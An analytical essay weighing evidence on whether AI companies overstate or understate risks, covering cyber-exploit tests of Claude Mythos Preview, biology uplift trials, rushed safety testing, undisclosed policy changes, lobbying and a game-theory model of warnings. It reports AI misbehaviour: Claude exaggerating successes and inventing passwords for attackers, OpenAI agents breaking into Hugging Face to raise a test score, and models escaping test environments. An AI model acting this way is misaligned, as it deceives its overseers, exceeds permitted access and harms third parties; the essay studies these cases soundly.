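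One of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview was the model's ability to build exploits and combine them into complete attacks, according to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a large jump in Anthropic's own tests. In a repeated experiment with known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced a working exploit 181 times, whereas an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts.

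At first, outsiders could mostly only guess. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus suspected that Mythos was less dangerous than it sounded but praised Anthropic's restraint. He quoted a friend who thought nobody could tell real concern from marketing.

### Outsiders confirm the jump in exploits

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, gave Claude Mythos Preview two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to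 finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6 had the next highest average, at 16 steps.

Ten attempts per model is a small sample. If the two models were equally good and had three successes in twenty attempts between them, all three would go to Mythos Preview about one time in ten. The average number of steps is better evidence because it also includes the unfinished attempts.

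AISI's network was also easier to attack than most real ones. AISI gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. Nobody defended the network, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, and could not say how it would fare against good defences. But the test may have understated the danger in one respect, because AISI capped the computing power for each attempt and the model was still improving when it reached the cap.

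*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked at a wider range of evidence. It combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure how well models build exploits, into one index. It then fitted a straight line to the scores of leading models since early 2025. Mythos Preview scored as high as the line predicted for a model released seven months later, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the line, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

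Some sceptics had found Mythos Preview no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI explains that some early tests used a preliminary version of the model, and that both models scored near the maximum on several older benchmarks, which hid the difference between them. Anthropic gave its partners a stronger version. In AISI's first tests, Mythos Preview failed to finish a second simulated network, modelled on industrial equipment. According to Epoch AI, the stronger version later finished that network too, in three of ten attempts.

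Epoch AI's index is less independent of Anthropic than it looks. Much of the jump came from four benchmarks, one of which AISI ran and another of which Anthropic built. Anthropic also supported the development of the other two, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, according to its first progress report on the programme, *Project Glasswing* (22 May 2026). Other developers' models took the same tests, so this is not evidence of cheating, but it means AISI's results deserve more weight than their small number suggests.

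Anthropic's claim of a leap in exploiting flaws therefore held up, at least against targets that nobody was defending. A video by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, went further and described Mythos as an AI that could break into almost any computer on Earth. Wiblin later wrote in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he regretted the line. He pointed out that only the best state hackers had shown they could break into iPhones remotely, and that Anthropic had not published enough to show its model could break into fully updated Windows, Mac or Linux machines. He still thought AI now mattered enough to computer security to demand a major response.

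### Finding flaws, and who paid for the search

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker because no good benchmark measures it, so observers rely on counts. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 well-known organisations recorded publicly. The number was 142 percent above its 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above in May.

The number of flaws that an organisation finds depends on how good its tools are and how much it searches. Suppose a company spends $100,000 a month on an older AI model and finds ten serious flaws a month. If someone gives it another $262,000 of usage a month, and the supply of flaws does not run out, it will find about 36 a month with the same model, a rise of 262 percent. Anthropic released a much better model and up to $100 million of free usage at the same time, so no one can tell from the counts how much each contributed. OpenAI had started a similar programme,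 which added to the spending. A fair test would give the old and new models the same code and budget.

Firefox offers a partial comparison. Its developer, Mozilla, fixed 271 flaws in one version while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Wiblin estimated from monthly totals that Mozilla made about 25 security fixes a month in 2025, about 65 a month in February and March 2026, when it was using Opus 4.6 with purpose-built software around it, and 423 in April. He concluded that the surrounding software and the new model had both made a large difference. His estimate does not hold spending constant either, but spending would have had to increase greatly to explain a sixfold rise within weeks.

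The best-known result on the other side comes from curl, a data-transfer program that runs on over twenty billion devices. In May 2026 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities from a Mythos scan of curl's code. After hours of checking, his team accepted one, of low severity. Three others were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the last was an ordinary bug with no effect on security. Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing", though he also wrote that modern AI tools in general were far better at finding flaws than anything before them.

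Mythos Preview found only one vulnerability in curl, and experts disagreed about whether this showed a weakness in the model or the strength of curl's security, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability*. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so the easier flaws were gone. Epoch AI took the result as a sign that earlier tools had already found whatever Mythos Preview could have found.

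The Mythos scan probably missed several flaws in curl. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced that a single release in October would repair 22 flaws, one of them "rather significant". By November the project had confirmed 81 during the year. Some of the 81 predate the scan, and newer code may have introduced others, but curl probably had more than one flaw left to find in May. Stenberg did not run the scan himself and did not know how much computing power it had used, so the result may reflect a brief search, a weaker model than Anthropic had implied, or both.

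Curl later joined a scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The company does not seem to disclose which model the service uses. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the first delivery in November listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities. His team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. He considered the reports high quality but thought the service was far too quick to call a bug a vulnerability.

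### Could small models have done the same?

The start-up AISLE argued that much cheaper models could recognise the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how the company isolated the faulty code and asked eight small or inexpensive models to assess it. All eight spotted a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as one of its main results. A subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related system, was harder. One model worked out the whole problem, another worked out part of it, and a third declared the code robust.

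AISLE sells a rival system for finding flaws and builds it from whichever models work best, so it profits if customers think the system matters more than the model. Its experiment also skipped the hardest part of the search, knowing where to look in a large program. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that AISLE gave its models detailed context and hints. Fort had acknowledged that the experiment did not show small models finding and exploiting such flaws by themselves.

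An outsider then suggested showing the models the repaired code. AISLE ran six models three times each on both versions and published the results. The models flagged the faulty code in all 18 runs and the repaired code in 12 of 18. Across the six models, an alarm therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.67, or 1.5, no better than an announcement from the hypothetical company that gains from alarm. At these rates, in a program with 10,000 sections of code, ten of them faulty, the models would flag all ten and about 6,700 sound ones. The actual number of false alarms would probably be lower, since repaired code resembles faulty code more than ordinary code does. One of the six models made no mistakes on either version, but three runs per version on one piece of code are too few to show that it is reliable.

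AISLE's stronger evidence is that its system, starting in mid-2025, before Mythos Preview existed, had found more than 180 flaws that outsiders confirmed, in over 30 projects. In a comment on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, Fort argued that, judging by public evidence, the system matched Mythos at finding new flaws and sometimes surpassed it.

That record supports part of the sceptics' case. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, calls it "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. The evidence does not establish this, because nobody has compared the models on equal terms. Epoch AI concluded more cautiously that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too. It thought the new model's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered. Even if Schneier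 is right, that is only partly reassuring, since it would mean that dangerous tools for finding flaws were already on general sale.

### How many of the flaws were serious?

In April, over 99 percent of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unrepaired, and describing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that withholding the details made some of their claims hard to verify. For several unrepaired flaws, they instead published a hash, a short code computed from a document that changes if even one word of the document changes. When Anthropic later releases the document, anyone can confirm that the company had written it by April and did not invent the discovery afterwards. Until then, nobody outside the company can tell whether the flaw is real.

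Anthropic also hired security experts to check a sample of 198 reports, and in April their severity ratings exactly matched the model's in 89 percent of them. By late May, outside firms and Anthropic's own staff had assessed 1,752 findings in open-source software that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6 percent as real flaws but only 62.4 percent as high or critical. Anthropic published these less flattering figures itself, then applied the 62.4 percent rate to all 6,202 findings rated high or critical and estimated nearly 3,900 serious flaws. This estimate assumes that the unchecked findings are as serious as the checked ones, although Anthropic's policy was to have the most severe checked first.

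The software's maintainers rated the flaws as less serious than Claude did. About five months into the project, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the ratings that Claude and maintainers gave the same findings. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 percent, so maintainers agreed with at most 56 percent of Claude's serious ratings. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells data on vulnerabilities and has an interest in seeming more reliable than Anthropic, but the ratings are public. The maintainers also have an interest, because a low rating makes their own software look safer, while the firms that gave the higher figure work for Anthropic. Whichever group is more accurate, Claude overrated the danger of many flaws.

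Garrity also found that Anthropic's published numbers did not match each other. Its dashboard listed 421 flaws as patched, while its detailed list showed 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. In July he had reported that the company was late publishing details of more than 150 findings. Schneier also complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it.

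Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up, so a low number of patches does not show that the flaws were imaginary. Anthropic (2026) reported on its dashboard that by 2 November outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings from Mythos Preview and other Claude models and confirmed 94.2 percent as valid. The company had reported 5,087 to maintainers, who had patched 629. "Valid" includes real bugs that someone had already reported or that the maintainer does not intend to fix, so Anthropic recommends the number of patches as a more reliable measure. The claim to have found thousands of real flaws has held up well, but the claim that thousands of them were severe is less certain.

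It is harder to test whether the flaws put anyone in danger. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found that attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, or 1.3 percent. The overall figure for the half-year was 1.4 percent, although it also counts attacks on flaws published earlier. Attackers had used only one of Anthropic's discoveries. Garrity concluded that the danger had been overhyped relative to the evidence so far. But Anthropic reported its discoveries to maintainers to keep attackers from using them. If the programme worked, few attacks would follow whether or not the model was dangerous, so their rarity is almost no evidence either way. For the same reason, Anthropic cannot cite it as proof that its precautions were necessary.

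### The release in June

The restriction on Mythos Preview looked less convincing after 9 June, when Anthropic launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Nine weeks earlier, the company had presented Mythos Preview as too dangerous to sell widely. Anthropic had written in its 22 May progress report that no company, including itself, had developed safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. By the launch 18 days later, it evidently thought it had developed them. Anyone who shared Sam Altman's suspicion of fear-based marketing could see the restriction as advertising for the next product.

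Anthropic responds that Fable 5 came with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A company can consistently call a model dangerous without safeguards and acceptable with them, and according to the May report, a general release would follow once the safeguards were ready. Anthropic also continued to restrict access to the abilities without those safeguards. In October it still required security professionals to qualify before using its strongest models with fewer requests blocked.

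The answer therefore depends on how well the safeguards worked, which the tests by AISI and Epoch AI cannot show because they measured the model's abilities. Epoch AI noted that GPT-5.5 had not caused a catastrophe either, but Wiblin gave several possible reasons for this, including working safeguards, slow criminals and break-ins that nobody had noticed yet. The restriction was modest as a costly signal, because Anthropic gave up about nine weeks of general sales and some free computing power. A company might do that out of real concern or for a great deal of publicity.

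### Espionage run largely by AI

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. The company said Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in only for a handful of important decisions.

Security researchers complained that they could not check any of this. Reports on hacking campaigns usually include indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses that help other defenders recognise the same attackers. Anthropic published none. One of the critics was Kevin Beaumont, who had helped discredit the MIT paper on AI and ransomware a few weeks earlier. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected an error that had made the attack look hundreds of times faster than it was. It changed thousands of requests per second to thousands of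 requests, often several per second.

The 80 to 90 percent figure is hard to interpret even if it is accurate. Suppose a campaign has 100 steps, and a person chooses the target, approves the break-in and decides what to steal, while the AI does the other 97. Counting steps gives the AI 97 percent of the work, even though a person made every decision that determined who got hurt. Weighting the steps by importance or required skill could give a much lower figure, but only Anthropic had the records needed to calculate it.

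Others have repeated the claim without adding evidence. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the American policy institute IAPS, states the 80 to 90 percent figure as fact. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* calls the campaign one of the first confirmed cases of its kind. Neither mentions an investigation by anyone but Anthropic, so neither independently confirms the claim.

Some of what Anthropic reported was embarrassing. The attackers had tricked Claude into helping them, and Claude had often exaggerated its successes and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work. A company that only wanted to advertise would probably have left out the invented results. The admission that hackers had misused Claude is weaker evidence of honesty, because it also showed customers and investors how capable the model was.

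Later incidents support a milder version of the claim. Between late 2025 and early 2026, a single attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government organisations. According to IAPS, the attacker compromised hundreds of servers and stole hundreds of millions of citizen records. CSIS reports that the attacker went from Claude's refusal to a live attack in only 40 minutes, but still personally directed every stage. Recorded Future (2026) found that most attacks involving AI in the first half of 2026 sped up familiar methods and were not fully autonomous. As a security vendor, Recorded Future gains from alarm, which makes its fairly calm assessment more credible.

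Anthropic was therefore right that attackers had begun using AI for much of the work in real break-ins. The only evidence that the AI ran most of this campaign is still the company's own account, and such campaigns had not become typical by mid-2026.

### Whether AI helps beginners in the laboratory

The companies worded their warnings about biology more cautiously, saying only that they could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 for this reason in May 2025. In a small trial, the company asked people to write plans for acquiring one of these weapons. Those who used Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. OpenAI ran a similar written test in early 2024 with 50 biologists and 50 students, and found only slight gains from GPT-4, too small to be statistically significant.

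Both companies tested written answers, but making a biological weapon also takes manual skill, which a beginner may not be able to learn from a chatbot. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic material. Because the assignment was random, any large difference between the groups would probably have been due to the AI.

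Only four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the core of the process. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

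These results count against the strong claim that the chatbots of 2025 could turn a beginner into a competent virologist, but they do not refute what the companies said. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6 to 12 percent, a trial of this size would still have missed the effect about three times out of four. The companies' claim was also easy to defend, because a small trial can almost never rule out meaningful help. Stating in advance how much help would count as meaningful, and then recruiting enough people to detect it, would have been more informative.

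The results are also limited because participants used models from mid-2025, which companies have since replaced several times. In computer security, AISI saw models go from struggling with beginners' tasks to completing most expert ones in about two years. Biology may not follow the same path, because a better model does not improve its user's manual skill. But the trial is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, whether someone cites it to dismiss a new warning or cites its 1.4 figure to support one. Repeating it with current models and several times as many participants would give a much clearer answer.

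## How risk is understated or left unsaid

In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York, worried that new scientific findings might bring restrictions on smoking. They chose to call for further studies rather than dispute the science directly, and other industries later copied them. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, an article for the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies take a radically different approach, with executives saying that AI could wipe out civilisation and so drawing politicians' attention away from documented harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. He notes that even the nuclear industry always played down its accidents.

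A company can cast doubt on a harm that might lose it a lawsuit and still warn about one that has not happened yet. Kayser-Bril mentions that experts for Meta and YouTube argued in a recent lawsuit that the evidence was too weak to blame their products for addiction. His main evidence of duplicity is an open letter of March 2023, in which Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models. None of them then observed it. But the letter asked every developer to stop, and someone willing to stop along with everyone else may see little point in stopping alone.

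AI companies can also understate a danger without disputing any findings. They can avoid testing for it, test in a hurry, publish the results late or in part, discourage staff from talking, or pay for campaigns against rules that would force them to do more.

### Tests that nobody ran

A company that has never tested its model for a dangerous ability can truthfully say it has found no evidence of one. The public then learns as little as if the company had hidden a bad result, though this is not threat deflation in the narrow sense, because the company has no evidence to leave out.

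The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, found that none of them runs human uplift trials, such as the one by Hong and colleagues, on its flagship model. OpenAI told the institute that outsiders finished testing its model only "after some period of broad internal use". The institute's earlier table, *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), records that Anthropic focused on biological risks when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ran no evaluations for chemical risks.

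A company may have innocent reasons to skip a test. An uplift trial, for example, can take months, by which time the model may no longer be on sale. But a company can also be better off financially if it doesn't know the result. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a one-in-five chance of revealing a danger that would force a $200 million delay. On average, testing then costs the company $41 million. If releasing a dangerous model would cost it $500 million in lawsuits and lost business, the test saves it $100 million on average and is worth running. If other people would bear most of the harm and the company would lose only $150 million, the test saves it $30 million on average, and the company does better by skipping it.

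The institute has its own interest in these findings. It organised the 2023 moratorium letter, and its grading panel includes the founder of a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The summary of results gives Anthropic and OpenAI the highest grade, C+, though the summary table gives OpenAI a C, and three companies received an F. These grades are opinions from people who mostly want stricter rules, but anyone can check which tests a company has published. The institute acknowledges that it has to trust official reports.

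When a company publishes no safety test results, outsiders often cannot tell whether it ran any tests. In July 2025 Musk's company xAI released its model Grok 4 without publishing any, and did not answer when Fortune (2025) asked whether a system card existed. Musk has called AI an existential threat since 2014, so someone who warns about AI in general can still say nothing about his own product. xAI has since become more open. According to *Silent Updates* (2026), its document for a later model, Grok 4.1, includes safety results and corrects an error in the company's earlier reporting.

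### Tests in a hurry

OpenAI allowed six months for testing GPT-4 but only days for its later model o3, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". Sources had earlier told Fortune (2024) that staff got nine days to test GPT-4o.

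These accounts come from people inside the process, most of them anonymous. In its own description of its work with outside testers, OpenAI stresses the quality of their access. It says it gave them early versions of its models, versions with fewer safeguards and, in some cases, the model's written reasoning.

The number of days a test lasted is a crude measure of how thorough it was. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 conversations, 1,000 test conversations will miss it about 90 percent of the time, and 30,000 will miss it about 5 percent of the time. Software can run 30,000 conversations in a day. A virologist needs longer to learn how to get the most useful answers from a model and then judge whether its advice would work in a laboratory, so a short deadline weakens that kind of test most. The more worrying part of the Financial Times report is the claim by some OpenAI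 researchers that the company no longer tested rigorously for biological weapons. A system card that gives the number of attempts and the hours of expert time would let readers judge how thorough the testing was.

### Late and partial publication

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it its most capable model yet. Two weeks later it had not published a safety report, which critics told Fortune (2025) broke promises Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. When a report did appear, an AI governance expert named Bankston called it "meager". He told Fortune that Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have a policy of withholding the results until the model was available to all users. The first explanation would mean that Google released the model without knowing its dangers, and the second that it knew them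 but made the public wait. Google had labelled the March version experimental, which fits the second explanation somewhat better, but people were already using it.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card in April 2025, saying that it was not a frontier model and did not need one. That may have been reasonable, but it leaves the company to decide which of its models need a public safety report.

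*Silent Updates* found that seven of nine developers now publish numerical safety results, and one of Anthropic's system cards runs to more than 200 pages. But it also found that nothing public ties those results to the version of the model that customers are using. Some of Google's model names, for instance, always point to the latest stable version, so a customer may be using a model that differs from the one in the report.

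Companies also change their safety commitments without always disclosing the changes. Most large developers publish a safety framework, which describes the tests they will run and what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments across successive versions of these frameworks and checked whether each company's own account of a revision disclosed what had changed. The companies' accounts did not disclose 64 percent of the material changes, or 30 percent if a vague mention of the subject counts as disclosure.

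Three quarters of the changes that Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. Companies failed to identify 70 percent of the weakenings and 52 percent of the strengthenings. We would expect similar rates if employees had simply forgotten to mention some changes, so the gap suggests that companies prefer to announce good news. But the gap is modest. Learning that a change was unannounced raises the probability that it is a weakening only from 75 percent to 80, because the likelihood ratio is 0.70 / 0.52, or about 1.3. Even among announced changes, about 65 percent would be weakenings.

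Companies also differ a good deal in how they disclose changes to their policies. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy of its policy showing every change since version 2.2, while xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Zhu's percentages depend on judgements about what counts as a material change. A Claude model from Anthropic coded the documents first, Zhu reviewed about a third of its decisions individually, and no other person coded the documents independently.

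Some information comes out late because companies are still looking for it. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of cases in which models had bypassed safeguards, escaped from test environments or done something similar. Many of these cases had not become public. In the most serious known case, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated through a message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to improve their results on a cybersecurity test.

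OpenAI replied that it would resume its paused training only with better safeguards. Altman admitted that the company's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked." Anthropic had already published some of its own figures. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model tried to escape from its test environment in 1.5 percent of runs, in experiments where it could not complete the task any other way.

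The total of tens of thousands of incidents may make the problem look worse than it is. It includes failed attempts and tests in which staff were trying to provoke bad behaviour, and most of the incidents are not known to have harmed anyone. A company that runs 500,000 tests and sees a problem in 4 percent of them will record 20,000 incidents. Readers need the number of tests and a breakdown of incidents by severity to tell whether the companies had been understating the problem or the total overstates it.

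### Keeping staff quiet

From at least 2019 until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The practice became public only after Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and gave the details to a reporter at Vox. Altman said that he had not known about the threat to people's shares and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken any back. The company released former employees from the promise.

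Non-disparagement agreements make a former employee's silence weaker evidence that they have no safety concerns. Suppose a former employee with serious concerns would speak out with probability 0.6 if free to do so and 0.1 after signing, while one without concerns would say nothing either way. Silence from someone free to speak has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.4, or 2.5, in favour of there being no concerns. After a signature, the ratio is 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1. Before 2024, anyone reassured by how few former employees complained was giving their silence too much weight and had no way of knowing it. OpenAI is not the only company to have used such terms. The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta actively enforces a non-disparagement agreement, which in its view undermines an otherwise reasonable whistleblowing policy.

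A company can also discourage research before anyone has a result to leak. In 2025, four people told Wired that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on how AI might damage the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that one of those who left, the economist Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team was under pressure to act as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". OpenAI said it had only widened the team's scope.

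Both accounts could be accurate. A team with a wider scope will publish a smaller share of work on job losses even if nobody suppresses anything. A list of the projects the team started, with the date and reason for each one it dropped, would separate the two explanations. Cunningham now works at METR, according to Gizmodo, so he has a professional interest in AI risk but no obvious financial reason to attack OpenAI. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Brundage also gave "more freedom to publish" as a reason for leaving, though he called the company an exciting place for many kinds of work.

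### Money against regulation

Two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on American elections, fought over AI policy in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that its largest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit associated with Public First on condition that none of the money went to elections.

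The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress across the cycle, and most of the Republicans they backed in close races lost. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

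Leading the Future denies that it wants to prevent all regulation. It says it supports federal rules and opposes rules that would stifle innovation. Its spending shows how much its donors care about the rules, but is little evidence of how dangerous they think AI is, because someone could expect a catastrophe and still consider a particular state law useless. Brockman's company asked for regulation in September 2026, while one of its safety researchers gave at least $428,000 to super PACs and candidates on the other side.

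Political spending could still hide risks from the public by making legislators afraid to raise them. The threat of an $8 million campaign might deter a politician from proposing that companies publish their test results, and the public would not see that this had happened. There is no good evidence yet of how often it does. Such deterrence does not seem to have worked in the New York race, since both leading candidates talked about AI safety and the side that wanted stronger rules spent almost twice as much.

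### Investors and chip makers who say the danger is exaggerated

In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a category error. He argued that AI is math and code, and no more wants to kill anyone than a toaster does. But he invests in AI start-ups, so he would probably say much the same if the danger were real. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance he would call the danger exaggerated if it is, and an 80 percent chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, so his statement should move a listener from 50 to 54 percent confidence that the danger is exaggerated. Listeners should adjust their views by a similarly small amount when a company that gains from alarm raises one.

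Readers can assess Andreessen's argument without knowing whether he is honest. It has the same problem as Seymour's thermostat comparison. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to get a better test score, whether or not they wanted anything. One break-in is very far from the end of humanity, but it shows that software can act against its operators' wishes without the motives Andreessen says it lacks.

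Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and that Amodei seemed to think it so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever claimed this. Huang's remark, like Altman's accusation of fear-based marketing, is mainly about Amodei's motives, and it adds almost no information about the danger. Huang briefly lost his post and has since returned to it, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), so he again speaks for a company that profits if officials consider its chips harmless.

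Nobody has shown that Andreessen or Huang is withholding evidence of danger, so the charge of threat deflation against them is as unproven as the charge of threat inflation against Amodei. People who reassure the public could still back their words with a warranty of the kind Grossman proposed. If they believe what they say, they would expect it to cost them little.

### Warnings that a rival can use

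A company may also keep quiet about a danger because a competitor would learn too much from the warning. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a company that holds proof that its AI has a dangerous ability. The company can publish the proof or withhold it, but cannot fake it. Publishing lets defenders protect themselves, for instance by repairing vulnerable software. But a rival that sees the warning may suspect that it is falling behind and speed up. Although the proof does not reveal how far the company's research has got, dangerous abilities are more common in advanced projects.

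The model uses these quantities, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple:

- *q* is the share of companies with such proof that are advanced, here 0.6.
- *u* is how strongly the rival must believe that the company is advanced before speeding up is worthwhile, here 0.4.
- *K* is what the company loses if the rival speeds up. An advanced company has a bigger lead to lose, so *K*<sub>H</sub> is 2 for advanced companies and *K*<sub>L</sub> is 1 for the others.
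- *b* is the company's reward for warning, which includes its own benefit from avoiding an accident and any publicity or subsidy.
- *C* is the highest possible cost of preparing a warning, here 5. Each company's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to *C*.
- *x* is the probability that the rival speeds up after a warning.

A company warns if its cost is below the reward, *b*, minus the expected loss, *Kx*, so the share of companies that warn is (*b* − *Kx*) / *C*.

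Suppose the reward for warning is 1.4. If the rival never reacted, 28 percent of both kinds of company would warn. Advanced companies would then send 60 percent of the warnings, and the rival would want to speed up after every warning. But if it always did, an advanced company would lose 2 by sending a warning worth 1.4, so only the less advanced would warn, and the rival would have no reason to speed up. In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after half of the warnings. Advanced companies then warn at a rate of (1.4 − 2 × 0.5) / 5, or 8 percent, and the others at (1.4 − 1 × 0.5) / 5, or 18 percent. At these rates, the rival believes the probability that a warning came from an advanced company is exactly 0.4, which leaves it indifferent between speeding up and not.

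Now suppose a government wants more warnings and adds a subsidy that raises the reward to 2.1.

| | Reward of 1.4 | Reward of 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced companies that warn | 8% | 12% |
| Other companies that warn | 18% | 27% |
| Rival speeds up after a warning | 50% | 75% |
| Rival's belief that the sender is advanced | 40% | 40% |
| Warnings per 1,000 companies with proof | 120 | 180 |
| Times the rival speeds up | 60 | 135 |

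With the subsidy, companies publish 50% more warnings, but the rival speeds up more than twice as often. An official who studied only the published warnings would notice nothing wrong, because they would be as accurate as before and come from the same mix of companies.

The subsidy improves safety only if the warnings lower risk more than the race raises it. In Ding's illustration, a warning lowers the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points, and a rival that speeds up raises it by 4. With those figures, each warning lowers the risk by 1 point on average when the reward is 1.4, but the benefit disappears when the reward is 2.1.

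Ding also proves that warnings always lower the risk of an accident if the company's only reward is avoiding that accident, because the company would have no reason to send a warning that made the accident more likely. Warnings may not lower the risk if publicity or a subsidy gives the company another reason to warn. In this model, publicity can make even true warnings harmful, whereas critics who call warnings marketing usually worry that they are false.

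Confidential reports avoid much of the problem. Suppose companies can also tell defenders privately, for a smaller reward of 1.2 because fewer defenders hear about the danger. Advanced companies will choose the private channel over a public warning if the expected loss from the warning is more than 0.2, the difference between the rewards. The rival therefore speeds up after only 10 percent of public warnings. About 24 percent of advanced companies and 26 percent of the others now report, publicly or privately, compared with 8 and 18 percent before. Per 1,000 companies with proof, defenders receive 248 reports instead of 120, and the rival speeds up 17 times instead of 60.

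By contrast, a law that forced every company to publish its proof would raise the rival's belief to 60 percent, and the rival would speed up every time. Given the accident figures above, each published report would then do more harm than good. Requiring companies to report confidentially to officials would avoid this, but the public would depend on those officials to say what the reports contained.

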